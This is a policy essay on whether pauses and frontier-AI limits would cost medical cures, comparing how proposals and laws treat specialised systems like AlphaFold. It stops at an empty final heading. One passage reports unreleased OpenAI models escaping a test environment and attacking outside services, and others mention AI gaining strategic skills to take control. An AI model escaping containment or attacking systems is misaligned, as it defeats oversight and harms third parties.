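# Specialised scientific AI and the warning that limits on AI will cost cures

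## The warning, the reply and the terms of the dispute

Researchers build specialised scientific AI for one kind of scientific task, such as predicting a protein's shape or estimating whether a new compound will be toxic. It is part of a wider political argument over whether governments or companies should slow development of the most capable AI systems. Opponents of a slowdown warn that patients will die waiting for treatments that faster AI development would have found. Many supporters reply that their proposals would not restrict specialised systems, and that medicine depends mainly on these.

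A recent version of the warning came in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. An opinion writer in Townhall, a conservative American news site, objected that a slowdown "could cause patient harm in the long term" through missed insights and delayed diagnoses. The writer cited the 1,614 medical devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by June 2026, and AlphaGenome, a Google tool that predicts how changes in DNA may affect gene regulation. The writer also cited OpenAI's account of a general-purpose model helping in the search for antibiotics.

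The reply comes in two versions, though neither speaker was answering that column. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) says that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. She says today's models alone could still transform medicine. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, goes further in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. She says AI is already helping medicine, but "it's not ChatGPT that is unlocking that progress". She credits scientists who build custom models from carefully curated data to solve one problem at a time.

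Rodriguez's answer is about existing general models, which would stay in use but stop improving, while Javorsky's is about tools that a well-drafted limit on frontier models would not cover and that could keep improving.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Townhall writer complains that politicians lump every kind of AI together, and people who want to restrict only one kind make the same complaint. Most of the column's examples are devices and tools that those people say they would leave unrestricted. The antibiotic work is the exception, because a limit on frontier models could prevent better successors to it. The writer also warns that alarm about AI might put patients, hospitals and investors off useful tools, a harm that no exemption would prevent. The evidence for this is thin. The column itself cites an American Medical Association survey from March in which 76 percent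 of physicians saw advantages for patient care, up from 65 percent a few years before, although the survey predates the September alarm.

### Terms

The forgone-cure warning is the claim that slowing or restricting AI will cause deaths by delaying or preventing medical advances. Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, says that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved.

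Developers build and train a specialised system, or narrow AI, for one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the standard medical example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which helps chemists see where a drug might attach. A specialised system trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, is also a biological model.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) recounts a story that OpenAI's Greg Brockman shared about a man who sought a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer with help from ChatGPT. Demsas notes that ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, but did not make the drug or cure the dog.

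A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI's Astra was one in the autumn of 2026. A model that counts as a frontier model one year may no longer count as one the next.

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a general-purpose model, that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal and can use other software. An agent searching for an antibiotic might review the literature, run AlphaFold on a bacterial protein and then pass candidate compounds to a toxicity predictor. The specialised systems make the predictions and the general-purpose model determines which predictions they make, so it is hard to say which of them found the drug.

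Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Many proposals use it as a threshold because frontier training needs huge numbers of chips, but it is only a rough measure of capability. Rodriguez compares a ceiling on compute to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. She cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose early-2025 model rivalled the best American ones and reportedly used a fraction of the computing power. Training compute also doesn't distinguish models by purpose, so a sufficiently large biological model would cross the same threshold as a chatbot unless the rule made an exception.

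Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but people in this debate set different thresholds for it. Harris describes a system more intelligent than all of humanity combined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a 2026 bill in the US Congress, includes any system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A lower threshold makes a ban on superintelligence more likely to cover general-purpose models that biologists already find useful.

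An exemption, or carve-out, leaves specialised systems outside a restriction. It can be explicit, meaning the text states it, or by scope, meaning it follows only from how the drafters define what they restrict. An exemption by scope can shrink if a legislator or regulator later changes the definition.

### The reply as an argument

Spelled out, the reply to the forgone-cure warning has four premises:

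1. The restriction covers only general-purpose systems at the frontier.
2. Specialised systems can deliver much of the medical gain that people expect from AI.
3. Lawmakers and regulators can tell specialised systems from general ones, both on paper and in practice.
4. Specialised systems can keep improving while developers hold general ones back.

If all four are true, the restriction costs few cures.

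The proposals differ in their wording, which determines whether a restriction applies only to frontier AI. According to its summary, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause "advanced AI development". The summary mentions no medical exemption, so a developer of biological models would have to check how the bill defines "advanced".

How much medicine can gain from specialised systems depends partly on what people mean by a cure. Demsas finds three meanings among AI executives who promise to cure cancer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools like AlphaFold that speed up drug discovery. In Brockman's dog story, a chatbot helps a person use existing science. Amodei relies on recursive self-improvement, in which models train better models until one can solve the problem. A halt to more powerful general models would not affect Hassabis's tools, but it would keep Brockman's chatbot at its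 present level and block Amodei's route for as long as it lasted. Exempting AlphaFold would therefore do little to reassure people who expect cures to come by Amodei's route.

A rule that separates specialised systems from general ones could cover too little or too much. It might miss an agent that combines specialised tools with a general model, as in the antibiotic example, if a company presented the agent as a medical product. Rodriguez describes a checkpoint system in which development stops when a model shows a dangerous capability, and one capability she considers is helping someone design a biological weapon. That system might also stop development of a powerful biological model that isn't general.

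Continued improvement is the easiest premise to overlook. Even if a restriction exempts specialised systems, their builders could lose newer general models that would have written their code or proposed their experiments. A restriction could also help specialised systems if Javorsky is right that the race to superintelligence draws money from medicine. She told the Center for Humane Technology that spending on the race and its infrastructure was more than $540 billion in 2026, against $7.2 billion a year for the US National Cancer Institute, at a time when venture funding for biotechnology was at a ten-year low. But the restriction would help only if the money moved to medicine, and investors who lose the chance to fund a frontier model have no obligation to fund cancer research instead.

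The more fully each premise holds, the fewer cures the restriction prevents. Let *s* be the share of AI's medical gain that specialised systems could deliver, *e* the share of that work that stays free of the restriction in practice, and *p* the share of the unrestricted work that goes ahead without help from newer general models. Then *s* × *e* × *p* of the gain survives the restriction, and the rest is lost. With invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, about 65 percent survives and about 35 percent is lost, so the loss can be substantial even when each premise is mostly true. The loss falls to zero only when all three shares equal one. This calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because it leaves out whatever existing general-purpose models would go on contributing.

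The total gain from AI matters as much as the share that comes from specialised systems. In *Must AI cure cancer?*, the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates that companies developed with AI. About 10 percent succeed overall, compared with roughly 6 percent historically, and AI could cut about three years from a drug's path to market. The largest improvements come in the first two phases of human trials. The analysts grouped the candidates by what the AI did, such as finding a target or designing a molecule, so the figures give an idea of the total gain but don't show how much came from specialised systems and how much from general ones.

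Some people who take the case for a slowdown seriously accept that it would have downsides. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, want the United States to prepare for a possible slowdown, but they list new cures among the benefits of AI that make slowing it a serious step. None of the four premises settles the separate question of whether a delayed cure counts as a lost one.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 calls for pacing

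The modern dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies did not pause their training.

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold. The other half went to David Baker for computational protein design. Supporters of limits now had a well-known example of a specialised system doing first-rate science.

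A year later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The statement concerned a kind of system that did not yet exist, rather than the next round of training, which had been the target in 2023. Javorsky addressed the medical promise directly the following spring. The Institute released the audio version of her essay, Javorsky (2026), in *AI vs Cancer*, on 16 March, and the interview with Harris followed on 30 April.

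The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies then signed an open letter about "pacing", the industry's word for deliberately slowing AI development. As Fist and Khan read it, the signatories are asking governments to help make it possible to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. That request is again narrower than the 2023 demand, and it directly concerns the self-improvement that Amodei's hopes for medicine rely on.

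EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reported that Amodei joined the call on the weekend of 12 and 13 September and included his own company in it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote in Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him within days. The developers then agreed with the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories.

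Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), says they unveiled the bill on 23 September and that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates its introduction to 3 September.

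In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. By 24 November the discussion had turned to how to coordinate a slowdown. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed using perplexity, which is ordinarily a score of how well a language model predicts text.

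In an article from 14 November, Thayer accepts that companies should stop racing toward self-improving AI, and he wants them to use the computing power to work on disease. Under his plan, each frontier developer would commit at least 75 percent of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. The president would direct the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme to which developers have promised $2.4 billion in compute, to cure cancer before his term ends. Thayer therefore supports a limit on frontier development but also holds that cancer research needs frontier systems, a combination that neither the usual warning nor the usual reply allows for. His plan depends on the claim that computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery, but he offers no biomedical evidence for this, and the successes he cites are in mathematics. A company could also meet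 the 75 percent target by serving chatbots and office software, without running any cancer experiments.

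## What pause and frontier-model proposals exempt

Most proposals to slow AI restrict training, so their effect on medicine depends on which training runs they cover. Thayer's plan would instead control how frontier companies divide up their computing power. Of the nine proposals compared here, three explicitly exempt specialised systems, two of them with conditions. Four leave specialised systems alone only because of what the drafters chose to target. One draft treaty makes no exception, and one plan would, by one account, temporarily halt all new training.

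### Limits aimed at general systems

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define them. It did not call for "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever-larger black-box models with unpredictable abilities. The letter does not mention medicine, biology or specialised systems. A protein predictor is exempt by scope, because nobody would describe it as a more powerful GPT-4. Javorsky and Harris both signed the letter.

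Nine days after the date on the letter, Future of Life Institute staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, and that it concerned only the largest developers. They called total training compute a good proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4" and said a pause could apply above some threshold, but gave no number. A compute threshold would also cover a large enough biological model.

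One danger the staff listed came from a specialised system. They wrote that researchers showed in 2022 that a model built to generate therapeutic drugs could instead generate new biochemical weapons. The Institute did not ask anyone to pause such models, but its example gives a regulator a reason to be wary of a blanket exemption for biology.

The Institute's statement of October 2025 targeted only superintelligence. No protein predictor is close to that, and no general-purpose model of the time was either. The statement began with the hope that AI tools would bring unprecedented health and prosperity. But it set no threshold, so someone would have to decide in advance which training runs might produce a superintelligence. A cautious regulator could set the threshold well below the frontier.

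Fist and Khan read the 2026 pacing letter as aimed at automated AI research. Training a drug-discovery model is not usually automated AI research, so it is again exempt because it falls outside the proposal's scope. The boundary is less clear when a biology laboratory has an AI agent design and test its next protein model, because the agent is doing specialised AI research. A law based on the letter would have to specify whether that counts.

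### Exemptions in words

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superhuman AI, refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. Writing in TIME on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If he had complete freedom to write the law, he "might carve out a single exception" for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided the training used no internet text and stopped before the AI began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban at all.

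Those conditions fit AlphaFold well, but they would exclude a biology model that also learns from papers on the web and any agent that plans its own experiments. Even for AlphaFold the protection is weak, because medical exceptions usually complicate international negotiations.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) gives the plainest exemption. It would allow developers to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they can guarantee safety, and it notes that this "does not target narrow AI systems, like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer". It counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if the model meets any one of three tests:

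- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's

PauseAI's proposal also calls for an international agency to approve new training runs for AI models above a certain size, and suggests one billion parameters as an example. This rule is not limited to general systems, and some protein models are already larger than that. A large specialised model would therefore probably be exempt from the ban but still need a permit.

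PauseAI also favours some measures that would apply to AI systems whatever their purpose. It would ban training on copyrighted material, which could affect biomedical models trained on journal articles. For the longer term, it asks governments to consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware. These limits could also affect developers of specialised systems, who use the same methods and chips as other AI developers.

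MIRI's technical governance team has written the most detailed rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. Its limits work in bands, and each step of one in the exponent means ten times more computation:

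- **Up to 10^22 FLOP:** developers may train without approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to do this much computation.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** developers must report the run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** the treaty prohibits the run. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times this amount.
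- **Further training of existing models:** the treaty prohibits runs above 10^23 FLOP.

All of this applies to specialised systems unless someone grants an exception. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, whatever the AI is for. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, including a company with an oversized protein model. A laboratory improving a pre-treaty biological model through further training would also face a limit ten times lower than a laboratory starting from scratch.

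Under Article IV, the coalition's technical body "may authorize specific carveouts" for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the middle band. The paper's main text is firmer, describing a coalition that encourages such carve-outs and makes them explicit, but the operative wording permits exceptions without requiring them. The United States or China could veto any carve-out.

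The protection for research is stronger. Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. It restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. The commentary on the article describes a broader ban, which would need to cover all research that might make AIs cheaper to train or more capable.

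The difference between those two versions would affect biologists, because many biological models use designs that came from language modelling, and a more efficient design for proteins might also work for language. The technical body would rule on such cases and could change the boundary later. Even a permitted new method would be delayed, because training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

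### Limits that depend on size alone

In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024), the Future of Life Institute's executive director, proposes a hard limit on the computation that goes into any one neural network. The rule does not name specialised systems, but in practice it would leave them alone. His example caps training at 10^26 FLOP, requires registration from 10^25 FLOP, and limits a model in use to 10^16 operations per second. Below the cap, he writes, development and research can continue "unimpeded".

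Aguirre expects specialised systems to fall well under this cap, and he notes that AlphaFold used only about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. But he would count all the computation that went into a model, including that used to make any existing network it builds on. The total for a cancer model built on a frontier model would therefore include the frontier model's compute. An international agency could also lower the cap as algorithms improved, and Aguirre expects such limits to interfere more with other kinds of computing over time.

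Aguirre describes a kind of system that fits neither of the usual categories, specialised and general. Developers could use half of the permitted compute for broad training and the other half for a narrow range of tasks, producing a system that is superhuman at those tasks and close to human elsewhere. His compute cap would allow such a system, but an exemption for narrow AI alone might not.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is much stricter. The draft, written at the AI company Conjecture, would ban systems above 10^24 FLOP and require governments to regulate those above 10^21 FLOP. It defines artificial intelligence to include any machine-based system that turns data into predictions, which covers protein predictors. Developers of regulated systems would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty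 makes no exception for science or medicine, so specialised systems would be exempt only if they were small enough to stay below the lower threshold.

Miotti's draft separately bans human-level AI, which he does define by its generality, as AI that is not confined to one domain. In the same article he bans "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", which his definitions extend to any system that poses severe risks to global or national security. A biological model that could help someone design a pathogen might therefore be banned, however narrow it was.

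The compute figures in these proposals are only roughly comparable. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, Aguirre uses 16-bit operations as his standard, and Scher and colleagues take the higher of two counts. Aguirre notes that the performance of AI hardware can vary tenfold with arithmetic precision and chip design. Whether a model near a threshold is legal could therefore depend on the counting method.

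The newest plan, *AI 2040* by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, may restrict specialised systems the most, at least for a while. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. *Introducing Plan A*, an account by one of the plan's contributors, describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the plan's central element.

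Descriptions of the pause differ. Semafor calls it a temporary pause of frontier AI research, which would presumably exempt biology. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes a temporary worldwide pause on all new training runs, probably through "inference-only verification", which would let data centres run finished models but not train new ones. Inspectors would not need to ask what a new model was for, so a new protein model would be delayed as well as a new chatbot. Hardlyworking1 adds that training would resume after a long period of negotiation. If that account is right, existing specialised systems would stay available but would not improve until the talks ended.

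### What happens to existing general-purpose models

Rodriguez replied to the warning about lost cures by saying that people would keep the chatbots they already have. Most of these proposals would allow that. The 2023 signatories wanted developers to keep making existing systems more accurate and reliable during the pause. Aguirre's example cap is above the compute of the models that were current when he wrote. Scher and colleagues see legitimate reasons to keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, and they permit further training up to 10^23 FLOP. But their treaty would require operators to switch chips off if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used.

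Miotti's draft treaty is the clear exception. Article II prohibits the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, although he summarises the main provision as a ban on development. Aguirre puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times that limit. Governments that adopted the treaty in 2023 would have had to withdraw GPT-4 from all users, including hospitals and laboratories. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

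Yudkowsky's position is harder to classify. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, but he did not call for GPT-4 to be withdrawn. Companies also use large clusters to serve chatbots to millions of people, so applying his plan literally could have ended much of that service.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Threshold | Specialised systems | Existing general-purpose models |
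|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 (Future of Life Institute) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No number | Exempt by scope | Stay in use and can improve |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs | A falling compute ceiling, no number | Possible explicit exemption for biology, which he would give up | Unclear, since large chip clusters would close |
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 (Miotti) | Development, possession and use | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation from 10^21 | No exemption | Banned above the cap |
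| *Close the Gates*, September 2024 (Aguirre) | Training and running speed of neural networks | Example cap of 10^26 FLOP, registration from 10^25 | Exempt by scope, because they are small | Stay in use below the caps |
| October 2024 proposal (PauseAI) | General systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or expected capability | Explicit exemption, but large models may need a permit | Stay in use up to GPT-4's level |
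| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No number | Exempt by scope | Stay in use |
| MIRI agreement, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Training runs and some AI research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval from 10^22 | Explicit for research, discretionary for large training runs | Stay in use, with limited further training |
| Pacing letter, 2026 | Automated AI research | No number | Exempt by scope, unclear where agents build them | Stay in use |
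| *AI 2040*, July 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Frontier research, or all new training by one account | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | None during the pause, by that account | Stay in use |

The date of a pause matters as much as its wording. If the laboratories had followed the 2023 letter, doctors and biologists would have been left with GPT-4 for the length of the pause. A similar halt in the autumn of 2026 would leave them with models of Astra's generation, so Rodriguez's reply is stronger now than it would have been in 2023.

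### What the laws cover

The main laws on frontier AI impose duties on developers rather than pausing training. They also define the models they cover more carefully than most of the proposals do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its rules on general-purpose models to those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, including safety testing and incident reporting.

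The Act separately exempts AI that is developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption covers a protein model used only for laboratory research, but not a diagnostic product for hospitals. The Act as adopted also classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk, so a medical system exempt from frontier rules can still be regulated.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developers used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaFold generates none of these. A model above the compute threshold can still fall outside the rules if it performs only a narrow set of tasks, such as speech transcription or weather modelling. The Commission's test is probably the clearest exemption by scope in any of these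 texts, because it depends on what a model can do as well as on its training compute.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, takes a similar approach with a higher threshold. It applies to "foundation models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably not meet that definition at any size. Developers of models above the threshold must disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but they may continue training.

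The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computation cost more than $100 million. It did not require the model to be general-purpose, so a very large biological model would have qualified, though the act exempted universities engaged in academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

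President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was stricter on biological models than on others. It required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Aguirre describes as a slightly weaker version of his own registration scheme. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The order did not forbid anyone to build such models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But it shows that a government worried about biological weapons may scrutinise specialised biological models more closely, while many advocates of a pause would exempt them.

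### Whether the proposals exempted AlphaFold

Supporters who say that their proposals exempted AlphaFold are mostly right that it would not have been restricted, though "exempted" is a less accurate description. Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 implies that AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, which is below every compute threshold in the table. However, the level at which Miotti would begin regulation is only five times that figure, and Aguirre gives an approximate ratio without specifying which version of AlphaFold he means. None of the nine proposals would clearly have taken AlphaFold away from the scientists who were using it.

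Few of the proposals guarantee an exemption for AlphaFold. PauseAI exempts it unconditionally, at least from its ban. Yudkowsky said only that he might exempt it. Scher and colleagues would protect research on specific applications but let an international body decide whether to allow large training runs. The other proposals would have spared AlphaFold because it was small or because it was not general, and small size would not protect a successor that needs far more computation. Supporters of the 2023 letter or the superintelligence statement can fairly say that AlphaFold was never the target. Supporters of Miotti's treaty cannot say that about specialised systems as a class, and supporters of *AI 2040* would first have to establish whether its pause covers all new training.

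## The case that specialised systems can deliver the cures

Exempting specialised systems from limits does little for patients unless those systems can do much of the medical work. Many advocates of limits believe they can. They usually begin by distinguishing tools, which people direct toward a task, from autonomous general systems, which might pursue their own goals.

### Tools and autonomous systems

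Aguirre starts from what narrow AI has already achieved. He thinks developers can probably train a system to do a task better than people do if the task can be specified precisely, for example with a measure of success that a computer can calculate. Predicting a protein's shape is a task of this kind, because researchers can compare the prediction with a shape measured in a laboratory. His argument applies only to particular steps in finding a drug, because curing cancer is not a task that can be specified this way.

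He concludes that humanity can have nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI without going far beyond the frontier systems of 2024. If some benefits need superhuman general AI, he says, people can decide to build it later, with care, though that will not satisfy patients who now need a treatment that depends on it.

Several people who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence take a similar view. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" but calls superintelligent machines completely unnecessary. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, also quoted there, says that controllable tools would deliver AI's benefits more reliably. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, has argued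 elsewhere for "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. The signatories describe what they want developers to build, and none of them offers evidence about biology.

A general-purpose system can also be a tool in this sense. Aguirre treats generality and capability as separate properties, and he says today's AI, including chatbots, mostly feels like an empowering tool because it does little on its own. A chatbot that answers a doctor's questions would count as a tool, but an agent that runs AlphaFold and other specialised software unsupervised for weeks might not. People who defend tools may therefore also be defending some general-purpose models.

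### Millidge's selective pause

The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out a more detailed version of the argument in September 2026. He thinks the only deeply dangerous AI is the narrow slice that helps to build better AI. He would stop developers from improving models' ability to do AI research and from working on the remaining obstacles to human-level general AI. He would also stop training on very long tasks that teach a model general strategic skills it could use to take control. Everything else could continue, including coding assistants for business software, theorem provers and successors to AlphaFold.

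Millidge calls basically all scientific discovery "completely safe", but later accepts that someone could use a strong biology model to make "super viruses". By "safe" he seems to mean that such a model would not improve itself and escape human control. He compares the risk of misuse with Google search, which also gave people access to dangerous knowledge, and expects existing laws and institutions to cope. The comparison is weak, because a search engine finds what someone has already published, whereas a model far better at biology than today's might design something new.

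He next claims that AI has no single general factor of intelligence. Models become good at whatever their developers supply data and practice tasks for, so their abilities are uneven. Both cost money and labour, so a company that builds them for automated AI research has less to spend on biology.

In *F Cancer*, Marcus offers some support for this case by quoting David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says that general models are not particularly good at biology or chemistry questions because they learned from human language. This is Ricks's impression, not a test result. Marcus thinks medicine also needs deeper forms of AI that reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. If he is right, a pause that stops research into AI's main remaining weaknesses could hold back medicine.

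A company could add the same biological data to a general model, so uneven ability alone does not favour specialised systems. Millidge therefore also claims that learning in one field helps only a little in another. He thinks that if a developer spent a frontier model's entire computation and data budget on biology, the model would probably be 10 to 100 times more capable in that field.

That factor is Millidge's estimate. He cites no measurement for it and doesn't say what would improve tenfold. It might mean a tenth of the errors or ten times as many useful drug candidates, and these would affect patients very differently.

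If biology currently takes 1 to 10 percent of a frontier training budget, giving it the whole budget would multiply its resources by 10 to 100. Ability would improve by Millidge's factor of 10 to 100 only if it grew in proportion to spending, and it usually grows more slowly. If it grew with the square root of spending, the gain would be a factor of about 3 to 10. Either gain also depends on the developer finding enough good biological data to use the money well.

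Millidge's safety claim also depends on weak transfer between fields. He thinks a biology model is very unlikely to become good at AI research by accident. If transfer is strong, a biology-only model would miss useful knowledge from other fields and might also pick up some of the abilities he wants to prevent.

Millidge says specialisation would still bring large gains under a strong cap on training compute. But a biology model trained with as much compute as a frontier model would exceed the ceilings in some of the proposals described above. Miotti's treaty would ban it, and Scher and colleagues' draft would have to make an exemption for it. The pause Millidge favours would therefore leave much more room for medical AI than either treaty, though he concedes it would be harder to enforce.

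He accepts that, in the long run, AI systems without self-improvement would be less intelligent overall, and other sciences would gradually fall behind where an unrestricted race would have taken them. He expects this to take longer than people might assume, partly because AI's abilities are uneven and partly because companies racing to improve their own models would outbid scientists for chips. He doesn't say when the losses would overtake the early gains.

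Even people who expect general AI to help medicine a great deal disagree about how much would be lost in the long run by limiting it. In an exchange on *The costs of caution*, one participant thinks that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would give medicine a massive boost, but perhaps not a century's worth of progress at once. Another replies that a century's jump is possible even with the bottlenecks. On the second view, a long pause would mean a large loss however well specialised systems did in the meantime.

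### Where the freed resources would go

Millidge thinks a pause on AI self-improvement could speed up medicine in the short term, because companies would have money, chips and staff to spare for fields such as biology. The companies could equally put these resources into advertising and chatbots.

Frontier companies have some interest in medicine. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026) reports that Anthropic set up biology laboratories to expand its drug-discovery work days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The company also announced a partnership with OpenEvidence to address shortages of doctors in 100 countries. But Anthropic made these investments without a binding pause, so they don't show how much more investment a pause would bring.

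Commercial incentives would mostly steer AI companies away from drug discovery. Coding assistants for business software are on Millidge's list of safe uses, and a company that could no longer automate AI research would already have the engineers and customers to sell more of them. Drug discovery would require laboratories, different expertise and years of waiting for revenue. Millidge predicts that the companies would become something like a "super google", but Google makes most of its money from advertising, not medicine.

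The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the 2025 statement, has the same worry about what the companies want to build. Hardin quotes him as wanting specific tools that help cure diseases and objecting to AI that imitates people and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". However, a ban on superintelligence would not affect the advertising business.

Even money that did reach medicine might not go where patients need it most. Marcus repeats Javorsky's point that new antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors must use them sparingly to avoid resistance. He also repeats her example of tanespimycin, an experimental cancer drug that was difficult to produce and had little patent life left, which made further investment hard to justify. Better AI might lower the cost of finding such drugs, but it would not give companies a reason to sell them.

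A better version of the redirection claim doesn't depend on what AI companies choose to do. If those companies stopped buying chips for self-improvement, prices might fall, and universities and drug companies could afford to train larger biological models. This follows from Millidge's point that the race prices everyone else out of the market. The benefit would be limited wherever biologists need data more than computation. AlphaFold needed little computation, and laboratory experiments would still need their own funding.

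A pause would probably help some medical research, mainly by making computation cheaper and freeing staff to work on drugs already expected to be profitable. Most of the money it freed would more likely go to software, advertising or investments outside AI. A government that wanted the money to go to neglected diseases would have to arrange that separately, for example by funding experiments or promising to buy new antibiotics.

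### Pierson's choice

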